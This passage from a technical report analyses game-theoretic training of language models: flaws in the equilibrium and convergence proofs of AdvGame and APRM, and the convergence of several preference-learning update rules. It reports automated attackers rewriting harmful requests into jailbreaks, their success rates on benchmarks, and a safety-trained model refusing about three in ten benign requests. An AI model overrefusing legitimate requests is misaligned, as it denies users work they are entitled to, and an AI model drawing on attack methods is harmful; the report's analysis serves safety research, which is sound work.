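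Paulus and colleagues argue for a unique equilibrium as follows. The defender's problem does not depend on the attacker's policy and separates into one problem per prompt. The KL penalty makes each one strongly concave, so the defender has a single optimal policy, π\*. The attacker's problem against π\* is also strongly concave, which gives a single attacker policy, ρ\*. (Here ρ is the attacker's policy, no longer the worst-case loss.) The pair (π\*, ρ\*) is therefore the only equilibrium.

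The argument is sound if the defender knows the seed s and its class c. But the defender in AdvGame sees only the prompt x. Its best reply is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(E[R(c, s, x, y) | x]/τ),

where π_ref is its reference policy, R is its reward and the expectation runs over the seeds that could have produced x. By Bayes' rule, each seed counts in proportion to how common it is multiplied by ρ(x | c, s), the probability that the attacker turns it into x. The defender's problems still separate by prompt, but the solution to each depends on the attacker.

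The π\* in the proof belongs to a better-informed player than the trained defender, and Paulus and colleagues come close to saying so. In their derivation, they note that the trained defender has to infer the class and seed from the prompt. In a second version of the method, they note that π\* depends on the seed although the defender's policy does not.

An equilibrium still exists when there are finitely many prompts and responses. Each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own policy, so the player's best replies form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem applies as before. A small example shows that the equilibrium may not be unique.

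Suppose one harmful seed makes up half the data, and the attacker can rewrite it as prompt x₁ or prompt x₂. Two benign seeds make up a quarter each, and the first can only become x₁ and the second only x₂. The defender can either refuse or redirect the user to general information. A refusal scores 0 for both compliance and deflection, and a redirection scores ½ for compliance and 1 for deflection. AdvGame instructs its judge to rate a flat refusal as weak deflection. Let τ be 0.1, let the reference attacker use both prompts equally, and let the reference defender redirect with odds of e^(−7.5), or about once in 1,800 responses.

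If the defender could see the seed, it would redirect 92% of the time on the harmful seed and 8% of the time on the benign seeds, whichever prompt it received. The attacker would have no reason to favour either prompt, and the even split would be the only equilibrium.

A defender that sees only the prompt redirects more often when the prompt is more likely to be harmful, because redirecting is worth 1 on a harmful seed and only ½ on a benign one. The attacker, who is paid for compliance on the harmful seed, prefers the prompt that gets more redirections. So the more the attacker uses a prompt, the better that prompt works. If h is the share of harmful rewrites that use x₁, the probabilities that the two prompts are harmful are

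p₁ = 2h/(1 + 2h) and p₂ = 2(1 − h)/(3 − 2h).

The defender redirects with probabilities q₁ = σ(5p₁ − 2.5) and q₂ = σ(5p₂ − 2.5), and the attacker's best reply is h = σ(5(q₁ − q₂)). These equations have three solutions.

| Harmful seed rewritten as x₁ | Redirections after x₁ | Redirections after x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 68% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6% | 12% | 68% |

Unlike in a zero-sum game, the players cannot combine equilibrium strategies from different rows. For example, an attacker from the first row and a defender from the third are not in equilibrium. Two training runs that each end near an equilibrium could therefore produce defenders that behave quite differently.

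At τ = 0.2 the even split is the only equilibrium left, so a strong enough penalty can restore uniqueness, but the strength needed depends on the rewards. Uniqueness would also return if the payoff were zero-sum, with each player's penalty counted as the other's gain. The payoff would then be strictly concave in the defender's policy and strictly convex in the attacker's, so the proof for the penalised preference game would apply here too.

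### What AdvGame achieved

The table shows Paulus and colleagues' main results for two small models. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are collections of test prompts, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
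| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models much safer and barely changed their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the Llama model stopped answering about three in ten benign requests that resembled attacks. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker, which seldom wrote convincing benign requests for the defender to train on. On DAN, another set of attack prompts, the Llama model still gave harmful responses 42.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% before training and 32.3% with Self-RedTeam.

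It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from playing a game. In one test on the Qwen model, the attacker learned the right format but not how to attack better. The defender still reached 5.1% on HarmBench, against 4.7% with a fully trained attacker, though the difference was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6% against 8.5%. The choice of weights for generating training text mattered more. The full method uses a running average of each model's recent weights, and when Paulus and colleagues used the current weights instead, the WildJailbreak figure rose to 49.5%. None of their tests isolates the effect of the zero-sum payoff, so their case for the general-sum form depends mainly on the argument about gibberish.

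Three other automated attackers obtained harmful responses from the finished Qwen defender on 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of requests, while AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request, succeeded on 11.3%. The most successful of the three writes unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker avoids because of its KL penalty. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the trained pair is out of equilibrium, but it does show that even an equilibrium of this game would protect only against opponents who write readable prompts.

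### APRM and the step from concavity to convergence

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, for example in mathematics, rather than only the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that rewrites correct steps to introduce errors, a method called APRM. The reward model gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets 1 if it writes a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The payoffs sum to 1 when the reward model catches an error and to 0 when it misses one, so this is also a general-sum game. Each player's payoff includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

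The existence proof cites Glicksberg and checks that the policies form convex, compact sets and that the payoffs are continuous. Because the penalties are not linear in the policies, the proof also needs each player's payoff to be quasi-concave in that player's own policy. This condition holds because the expected reward is linear and the penalties are concave, so an equilibrium exists in probability space.

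The convergence proof has a more serious gap. Juneja and colleagues state that if each player's payoff is strongly concave in its own policy, the game is strongly monotone, and they conclude that optimistic gradient updates converge to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. To test the first inference, let one player choose a number u and the other a number v, with payoffs

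−τu²/2 + cuv and −τv²/2 + cuv.

Each payoff is strongly concave in its player's own number for any τ > 0. The combined gradient field is (−τu + cv, −τv + cu). For two points that differ by Δu and Δv, the product in the monotonicity condition is

−τ(Δu² + Δv²) + 2cΔuΔv.

With Δu = Δv = 1, this equals 2(c − τ), which is positive if c > τ, so the game is not monotone. Both conclusions then fail. If u and v start at the same small positive number, each gradient step of size η multiplies both by 1 + η(c − τ), moving them away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). Optimistic updates also move them away from it. If u and v must lie between −1 and 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are also equilibria.

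Strong concavity limits how a player's gradient changes with its own strategy, but monotonicity also depends on how that gradient changes with the opponent's strategy. In a zero-sum game, the two players' cross effects cancel. If the second payoff contained −cuv, the product would be −τ(Δu² + Δv²) for every c. Munos and colleagues' monotonicity proof relies on this cancellation, so it does not carry over to a general-sum game.

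APRM's own rewards violate the condition too. Suppose the generator writes a correct step with probability g and a wrong one otherwise, and the reward model accepts the correct step with probability q, with its verdict on the wrong step held fixed. The reward model's payoff then contains g(2q − 1), so its gradient in q rises by 2δ when g rises by δ. The generator's reward does not depend on q. If g and q both rise from ½ by a small δ, the rewards contribute 2δ² to the product. With the published settings of 0.01 for both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, the penalties subtract only about 0.08δ² for each player. The product is therefore about 1.84δ², which is positive, so the game is not monotone.

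APRM may still converge. Monotonicity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and in this two-step example the generator learns to avoid correct steps. But the proof gives no reason to expect it. A valid proof would need penalties strong enough to outweigh the cross effects, or an argument that uses the particular structure of the rewards.

The theorem also switches between policies and network weights. The KL penalty makes the payoffs strongly concave in the policies, but Juneja and colleagues define the gradient field over the weights, where the payoffs need not be concave. In practice they update one player for five steps while freezing the other, whereas the theorem uses a joint update. They acknowledge most of this in a footnote, writing that an equilibrium in policy space need not correspond to any setting of the weights, that gradient training may not find it, and that they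 do not claim to find it. The footnote is a more reliable guide to the result than the introduction, which claims "provable linear-rate convergence to a Nash Equilibrium".

APRM seems to produce a better reward model. Juneja and colleagues used it to guide four language models on five sets of mathematics problems and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier trained reward model. Weighting each set equally, their scores give a gain of about 2.3 points. With one of the four models, removing the optimistic updates lowered overall accuracy from 85.2% to 79.2%, and removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 80.9%. Both components evidently help, but the scores measure how well the reward model guides other models, which it can do well without being near an equilibrium with its generator.

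## Choose an update rule for response probabilities

The convergence proof for APRM fails because its game is not monotone. The preference game between two policies is monotone, but the simplest updates can still fail to converge, even if training can set the probability of every response directly. When preferences form a cycle, these updates circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. Better rules converge, some to the original equilibrium and others only to the regularised one, which KL penalties pull towards the reference policy.

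### Why plain updates spiral outwards

Let x minimise and z maximise f(x, z) = xz, which has its only equilibrium at (0, 0). Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent replaces x with x − ηz and z with z + ηx. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηz)² + (z + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + z²),

so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). A smaller step slows the drift but does not stop it. At η = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 139 steps. If the players update in turn, the quantity x² + z² − ηxz stays constant, so for small η they circle forever at roughly the same distance.

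The standard update for probabilities is multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The update rule raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate against the current policy. Because the game is symmetric, a single policy can act as both players by playing against itself.

In the A, B, C game, A has the highest win rate against the uniform policy, so one step of size 1 from that policy raises A's probability to 35.6% and lowers B's and C's to 32.2% each. The KL divergence KL(π\*‖π_t), which measures how far the current policy is from the equilibrium policy π\*, rises from 0.0872 to 0.0883.

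No step size avoids this. For any equilibrium policy π\*, the update changes the divergence by

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π\*‖π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) − η P(π\* ≻ π_t).

If π\* gives every response positive probability, every response wins half the time against it, so the last term is η/2. The current policy π_t also ties with itself, so the average of P(y ≻ π_t) under π_t is ½, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm is at least η/2. The divergence therefore never falls, and it rises unless all responses have the same win rate against π_t. Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C game, with a step size of 1, the policy completes a circuit in about 63 steps, and each circuit increases its distance from equilibrium by about 37%.

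Multiplicative weights converges if one response beats all the others and the steps are small enough. That response wins more than half the time against any policy that mixes in other responses, so its probability grows at each step. Multiplicative weights can fail to converge when the equilibrium is a mix of responses. *COMAL* simulated a three-response cycle with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80% and found that multiplicative weights moved away from the equilibrium. Two published training methods, iterative IPO and self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), also moved away, since the first is equivalent to multiplicative weights up to sampling error and the second approximates it. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one response almost every time. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), the path of multiplicative weights can be chaotic in the formal sense.

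### The average converges, but someone has to store it

The average of all the policies along the way does approach equilibrium. For any fixed policy π, the update satisfies

KL(π‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π‖π_t) − η [P(π ≻ π_t) − ½] + η²/8.

The last term comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which applies because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Adding up T steps and dividing by ηT gives

P(π ≻ π̄) − ½ ≤ KL(π‖π₁)/(ηT) + η/8,

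where π̄ is the average of the T policies. If training starts from the uniform policy over N responses, the divergence on the right is at most log N. The best choice of η then bounds the exploitability of π̄ by √(log N / (2T)).

An opponent that exploits one part of the circuit loses on another part, so it gains little against the average. Reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes at most about 5,500 steps with three responses, and 58 million with the 10^5000 responses from the earlier token count. Regret is the total shortfall against the best fixed strategy. *Optimism Without Regularization* cites a two-by-two game in which the regret of multiplicative weights grows like √T, so this style of proof cannot establish a rate faster than 1/√T for the average in general.

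Averaging policies is easy when each one is a short list of probabilities. To average language models, a developer has to keep every policy and draw one at random for each response. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand of them take about 14 terabytes.

In fictitious play, an older method, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. This requires samples from all of those policies during training as well. Munos and colleagues give this requirement as a reason to look for last-iterate convergence, where the current policy itself approaches equilibrium.

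### Pull each step towards the reference

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference μ,

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

and then takes a multiplicative-weights step from that mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

Let π_τ\* be the regularised equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

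KL(π_τ\*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ\*‖π_t) + 2η².

At each step, the pull towards μ shrinks the divergence by a fraction ητ, and the update adds an error of at most 2η². If η stays fixed, the bound converges to 2η/τ. If η shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), starting from t = 0, we get the earlier bound of 8/(τ²(T + 1)), an O(1/T) rate. With τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

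With a fixed step size, Nash-MD stops short of the regularised equilibrium, π_τ\*, and a tighter proof would not change that. The equilibrium is a best reply to itself, but Nash-MD updates the policy to reply to the mixture, so π_τ\* is generally not a fixed point of the update. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* shows this pattern in simulations, where Nash-MD converged quickly at first and then levelled off.

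Changing the opponent removes the problem. Mirror descent on the penalised game uses the same mixture as its starting point but plays against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

*COMAL* shows that if η is at most τ/(τ² + ½), then after T steps

KL(π_τ\*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^T KL(π_τ\*‖μ),

provided training starts at μ. (The formula counts the starting policy as π₀.) This is a linear rate. At τ = 0.1 the largest permitted step is about 0.2, and about 470 steps cut the divergence by a factor of 100. At τ = 0.01 the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps.

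Shani and colleagues use the same update for conversations with several turns, but the convergence rate they proved earlier depends on the smallest probability that μ gives any response, a dependence *COMAL*'s rate avoids. Judging by these bounds, mirror descent with a small fixed step is better than Nash-MD when the probabilities can be adjusted directly.

The step-size limit explains why the policies spiralled slowly outwards in the earlier section on the KL penalty. Feeding a policy back into the fixed-point equation is the same as mirror descent with η = 1/τ, so τ = 0.1 gives a step size of 10. Near the regularised equilibrium of the A, B, C game, mirror descent converges only with step sizes up to about 9.4. Averaging the old and new log-probabilities cuts the step size to 5, and the iteration converges. The theorem's limit is far below 9.4 because it has to hold for every game.

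### Move the reference

The updates above leave the shift that the penalty causes. Proximal-point methods remove it by solving a penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. *COMAL* does this with the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

This is multiplicative weights with step 1/τ, except that each response is compared against the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy appears on both sides of the update, so each round requires an inner loop. *COMAL* uses mirror descent for that loop.

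On f(x, z) = xz, the same change divides the distance by √(1 + η²) instead of multiplying it. In the preference game, the proof takes two lines. Write the update as

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ − c,

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging over π_{t+1} gives KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) = 1/(2τ) − c. Averaging over an equilibrium policy π\*, which wins at least half the time against π_{t+1}, gives

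KL(π\*‖π_t) − KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) ≥ 1/(2τ) − c = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

So each round reduces the policy's divergence from the original equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new policy and the old one. In the A, B, C game with τ = 0.1 and a uniform start, the divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0872 to 0.0377, 0.0194 and 0.0103 in the first three rounds, and exploitability falls from 0.067 to 0.022, 0.016 and 0.013. A method with a fixed reference would stop at the regularised equilibrium, which is the result of the first round.

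A smaller τ means fewer rounds, but each round takes more inner steps. Near this equilibrium, a round at τ = 0.1 halves the divergence and a round at τ = 0.01 divides it by about 100, so seven rounds at τ = 0.1 reduce it roughly as much as one round at τ = 0.01. If each inner loop has to cut its own error by a factor of 100, the mirror-descent bound gives about 3,300 inner steps for the seven rounds and 46,000 for the single round. The developer can also change τ between rounds, and τ need not shrink over time.

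*COMAL* proves that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game but gives no rate. The theorem assumes that each inner problem is solved exactly and that some equilibrium uses every response the starting policy can produce. The second assumption is strong because every response the starting policy can produce, including gibberish, would have to tie with the equilibrium policy. The two-line argument requires only that the starting policy can produce every response the equilibrium uses, so the divergence falls even when the second assumption fails.

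Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), which also resets its reference, converges linearly to the regularised equilibrium. Later papers disagree about how fast it converges to the original equilibrium. *EGPO* lists only eventual convergence, while *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists about 1/ε² steps to reach a duality gap of ε.

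A proximal-point method can also keep the original reference. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses both the fixed reference and the policy from the previous outer round as anchors. The fixed anchor makes the regularised equilibrium the target, while the moving anchor steadies training and removes the convergence proof's need for a minimum value of τ. The proof covers policies with trainable parameters, under assumptions about the game over network weights.

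### Look ahead before updating

An extragradient method avoids the inner loop by approximating the proximal step with a trial step. On f(x, z) = xz, the players first compute x' = x − ηz and z' = z + ηx. They then update from the starting point using the gradients at the trial point, setting x ← x − ηz' and z ← z + ηx'. Each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.25, this factor is 0.970, which matches the exact proximal step to three decimal places, while the factor for simultaneous descent-ascent is 1.031.

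The same method corrects the first step in the A, B, C game. From the uniform policy, one step of multiplicative weights with η = 1 gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322) and raises the divergence from equilibrium from 0.0872 to 0.0883. If we use that policy only as the opponent and take a second step from the uniform policy, the divergence instead falls from 0.0872 to 0.0861.

*EGPO* adds the pull towards the reference to both steps:

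π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+½})).

With exact win rates, *EGPO* brings KL(π_τ\*‖π_T) to at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value after T updates. Each update needs two rounds of win rates. In the paper's simulations with directly adjustable probabilities, *EGPO*'s advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty shown. At larger values of τ, mirror descent did about as well with one round per update.

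The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is about 0.14, and about 325 updates of that size cut the divergence by a factor of 100. With a million responses, the largest permitted step is about 0.0000005. The same limit affects the paper's result for the original game. If τ shrinks in proportion to ε, *EGPO* reaches a duality gap of ε within a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηε), which grows with the number of responses because η must shrink.

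The analysis of *EGPO* allows for noisy win rates. If the estimates have independent errors with variance parameter σ², the bound on the divergence gains a term of 4σ² log(3N)/τ, which more updates or smaller steps don't reduce. With three responses and τ = 0.1, a single comparison per response (σ² = ¼) gives a term of about 22. This makes the bound useless, because the divergence from a uniform start is at most 1.1. Lowering the term to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response in every round. The actual effect of noise may be smaller than this worst case, but a linear rate with exact win rates is a poor guide to how many human judgements the method needs.

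Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 mirror-prox method is the general form of this two-step update and allows distances other than KL.

### Reuse the last look

Optimistic updates save the second round of win rates by using old ones for the trial step. In optimistic multiplicative weights,

π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t−½})),
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+½})).

The rule uses the win rates against π_{t+½} twice, to finish the current update and to start the next. Each step from one trial policy to the next counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, which extrapolates the opponent's movement. On f(x, z) = xz with η = 0.25, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor that approaches 0.966 per step, slightly better than extragradient with half as many evaluations.

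(Anyone implementing this from Chen and colleagues' paper should use the update in its experiments section, which is the one above. The general formulas earlier in the paper minimise the win rate as printed, and the parametrised version there does not match them.)

According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), the average of the policies from this update converges at a rate of O(1/T), compared with O(1/√T) for plain multiplicative weights. ONPO, a preference-learning method built on optimistic mirror descent, is likewise guaranteed to reach a duality gap of ε in about 1/ε steps. This guarantee also covers only the average policy, so the storage problem returns.

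The last policy can converge at a linear rate without any KL penalty. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues assumed that the game has only one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues instead assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, as *COMAL*'s theorem does. With two responses, this condition holds only if they tie exactly. With any even number of responses, it holds only for exceptional sets of win rates, because an antisymmetric table of even size usually has no mixture against which every row breaks even. If the condition holds and there are many equilibria, the starting policy determines which one the method reaches. A uniform start leads to the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly.

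Convergence has two stages. In the first, called the burn-in, the policy may oscillate, and a response that has become very rare may have to grow back. With a multiplicative update, this takes about −log π(y) / (η × margin) steps, where the margin is the response's winning margin. A response with probability e^(−50) and a margin of 0.1 takes about 500 steps to recover at η = 1. The burn-in ends once the divergence from equilibrium is below p, the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives any response. From then on, the divergence shrinks exponentially at a rate of order η²p³κ² per step. The constant κ is the smallest value of m/d over all policies, where m is the largest margin by which any response beats or loses to the policy and d is the policy's distance from the equilibria.

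In the A, B, C game, p = 1/6 and κ = 0.15, and a uniform start is already past the burn-in. With η = 1, the expression for the rate is about 0.0001 per step, ignoring an unspecified constant, while the true rate near equilibrium is about 0.01. Chen and colleagues say their bounds are probably not tight. Their bounds still improve greatly on Wei and colleagues' bound, which has exp(−3 log N/p) in place of p³. For this game, the exponential factor is about 3 × 10^(−9), while p³ is about 0.005.

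The smallest probability p is at most 1/N, so for a language model with 10^5000 possible responses, the guaranteed rate is practically zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* reports a lower bound by Cai and colleagues (2024) showing that, for any number of steps fixed in advance, there is a game in which the last policy is still well short of equilibrium. No general proof can therefore remove the dependence on the game.

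Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten responses. The duality gap was noisy but fell at a linear rate in every game, whereas methods with a penalty of 0.001 levelled off at a gap set by the penalty. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the method on a language model.

### Solve small games exactly

If the list of responses is short enough to fill in a table of preferences, there is no need for an update rule. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that linear programming solves any finite zero-sum game. For the preference game, the program is to choose π and v to

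maximise v, subject to Σ_j π(y_j) P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every i,

with the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. Each constraint says that π wins at least a fraction v of the time against one response. For A, B and C there are three constraints, and the solution is the equilibrium found earlier, with v = ½. If the game has several equilibria, the solver may return any of them, so two runs with different software can disagree without either being wrong.

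*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies this to language models without training them. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses to a prompt from a reference model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, solves the linear program and samples the final answer from the solution. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

The result is an equilibrium among the sampled responses under the preference model's judgements. How close it is to an equilibrium of the full game depends on the preference model's error e and the coverage C. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true preferences for pairs drawn from the reference model. Hosseini and colleagues define C as a maximum over policies, which equals 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference model gives any response. They prove that the expected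 duality gap is at most 3eC if N is at least 4C log(2/e).

For three equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.09 from 64 samples. The bound is uninformative for a language model, because some responses are so unlikely that 3eC is far above 1, the largest possible gap. A better algorithm would not help much, since Hosseini and colleagues also construct games in which every method using the same preference model has a gap of at least eC/(2√2).

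The construction shows why rare responses can harm performance so much. Suppose there are K equally likely responses and the preference model slightly favours the first over all the others. In one world the model is right, and in another the second response narrowly beats the first. The worlds differ only on this pair, which comes up with probability 2/K², so a large error on it barely raises the average error e. No algorithm can tell the worlds apart, so the best option is to split the probability between the two responses.

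Sampling can also miss a good response. If a response beats every other response and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, 64 samples omit it 53% of the time. Best-of-Nash then gives it only 47% of the time, and an opponent that always gives it wins 76% of comparisons. Best-of-Nash reweights responses sampled from the reference model, so producing one that the model almost never gives would still require training.

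Hosseini and colleagues also offer a faster solver, Nash Mirror Descent, that replaces the linear program with optimistic updates:

π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/2),
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/2).

It returns the average of the policies π_t. Averaging takes almost no computation here, because each policy is a list of N numbers, not a separate language model. The number of comparisons is the same as before, and the guarantee on the duality gap is slightly weaker, at 5eC. With 64 samples and eC = 0.03, the theorem requires 294 updates, each of which multiplies a 64-by-64 table by a list of 64 numbers.

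### The methods side by side

In the table, one evaluation means finding every response's win rate against one policy. The memory column counts policies but not the preference model. T is the number of steps, and the rates assume exact win rates except in the last row. "Original" and "regularised" refer to the two equilibria.

| Method | Target | What converges | Rate | Evaluations per step | Policies in memory | What the proof assumes |
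|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | Exploitability O(1/√T) | 1 | All T | Step size suited to T |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last policy | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | 1 | 2 | Shrinking steps |
| Mirror descent on the penalised game | Regularised | Last policy | Linear, factor 1 − ητ/2 | 1 | 2 | η at most τ/(τ² + ½) |
| Moving reference (COMAL) | Original | Last policy | None proved | 1 per inner step | 2 | Exact inner solutions, and an equilibrium that uses every response the starting policy can produce |
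| Extragradient (EGPO) | Regularised | Last policy | Linear, factor 1 − ητ | 2 | 3 | η at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1) |
| Extragradient with τ proportional to ε | Original, to within a gap of ε | Last policy | About 1/(ηε) steps | 2 | 3 | As above, with a uniform reference and start |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, averaged | Original | Average | O(1/T) | 1 | All T | Suitable fixed step size |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last policy | Linear after a burn-in, at a speed that depends on the game | 1 | 2 | An equilibrium that uses every response, and η times the largest margin below ½ |
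| Linear programming | Original | No iteration over policies | Exact, up to solver precision | N(N − 1)/2 comparisons in total | 1 list of N probabilities | A complete table of preferences |
| Linear programming over samples | Original | No iteration over policies | Expected gap at most 3eC | N(N − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt | 1, the reference model | N at least 4C log(2/e) |

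## Move from response probabilities to network weights

The convergence results for the update rules assume that training can set the probability of every response directly. But a language model computes those probabilities from its weights, and training can change only the weights. Restricting training to the weights can flatten the payoff as a function of the weights, make the equilibrium policy unreachable, or leave the game without an equilibrium. Natural gradients, regression and very wide networks each solve some of these problems.

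### One weight and two responses

A network usually outputs one number per option, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits θ_y into probabilities:

π(y) = exp θ_y / Σ_z exp θ_z.

With two responses, only the difference θ between the logits matters, and the first response has probability σ(θ). This is the one-weight network from the start of the report, in which people prefer the first response 70% of the time. Apart from a constant, the payoff is 0.2σ(θ), and its first two derivatives are

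0.2 σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) and 0.2 σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))(1 − 2σ(θ)).

The payoff is convex in the weight θ when θ is negative and concave when θ is positive. Always giving the first response would require an infinite θ, and gradient ascent moves towards it slowly because the first derivative approaches zero as θ moves far from zero in either direction. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 1, gradient ascent takes about 1,050 steps to reduce exploitability to 0.001 and about 10,000 to reduce it to 0.0001.

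With a KL penalty and a uniform reference, the first derivative becomes σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))(0.2 − τθ), which is zero only at θ = 0.2/τ. The regularised equilibrium therefore has a finite weight, which is 2 at τ = 0.1 and 20 at τ = 0.01. The payoff is still not concave, but it rises up to the solution and falls beyond it, so gradient ascent with small steps reaches it. This argument depends on having one weight and two responses.

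### When the network cannot produce the equilibrium

The equilibrium of the A, B, C game gives the three responses probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose the network computes a single number h and gives A, B and C the logits h, 0 and −h. Their probabilities a, b and c are then proportional to e^h, 1 and e^(−h), so b² always equals ac. In the equilibrium, b² is 1/36 but ac is 1/6, so no value of h produces the equilibrium probabilities.

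The network's policies do not form a convex set either. An even mixture of "nearly always A" and "nearly always C" gives A and C equal probabilities and B almost none. The network cannot represent this mixture, because whenever it gives A and C equal probabilities, it must give B the same probability.

When this network trains against a copy of itself, the derivative of its win rate with respect to h is

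b(0.3a + 0.2c − 0.2b).

This is positive for every h, because b² = ac makes 0.3a + 0.2c at least 0.49b. Training therefore pushes h upwards, and the policy converges to always answering A. The run looks successful because the policy stops changing and the gradient shrinks to zero, even though C beats A 60% of the time and the same network would produce C almost every time if h were very negative.

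No other h is an equilibrium, because the derivative is never zero. Always answering C is not an equilibrium either, because the uniform policy, at h = 0, beats it 53.3% of the time. The least exploitable policy the network can produce gives A, B and C probabilities of about 19%, 31% and 50%, and has an exploitability of 0.043. Self-play moves away from this policy and ends at an exploitability of 0.1.

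Randomising over h restores the equilibrium. A player can use the uniform policy with probability 1/2, answer A with probability 1/6 and answer C with probability 1/3. Its overall probabilities of answering A, B and C are then exactly 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A developer could do this by storing several sets of weights, or by feeding the network a random number as an extra input.

Transformers have a milder version of the same restriction. The last layer typically multiplies a vector of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix with one row for each token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logits at any point in a response therefore lie in a subspace of only a few thousand dimensions. It is unclear how often this excludes an equilibrium.

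### Natural gradient undoes the softmax

Suppose the network is a full softmax table, with a separate logit for every response. Every policy that gives all responses some probability is now available, but the gradient is still distorted. The derivative of the win rate with respect to the logit of y is

π(y) [P(y ≻ π') − P(π ≻ π')].

The bracketed term is how much better y does than the policy as a whole. Because it is multiplied by π(y), a rare response gains little, however good it is.

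Natural policy gradient removes this factor. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far a small change in the parameters moves the distribution. For a softmax table this matrix is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiplying the matrix by the list of brackets gives back the gradient above, because the brackets average to zero under π. The natural gradient is therefore the list of brackets itself, up to a constant, and a step of size η gives

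π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π')).

The term P(π ≻ π') is the same for every response, so normalising the probabilities cancels it and leaves the multiplicative weights update. Adding the KL penalty to the payoff turns the same step into mirror descent on the penalised game.

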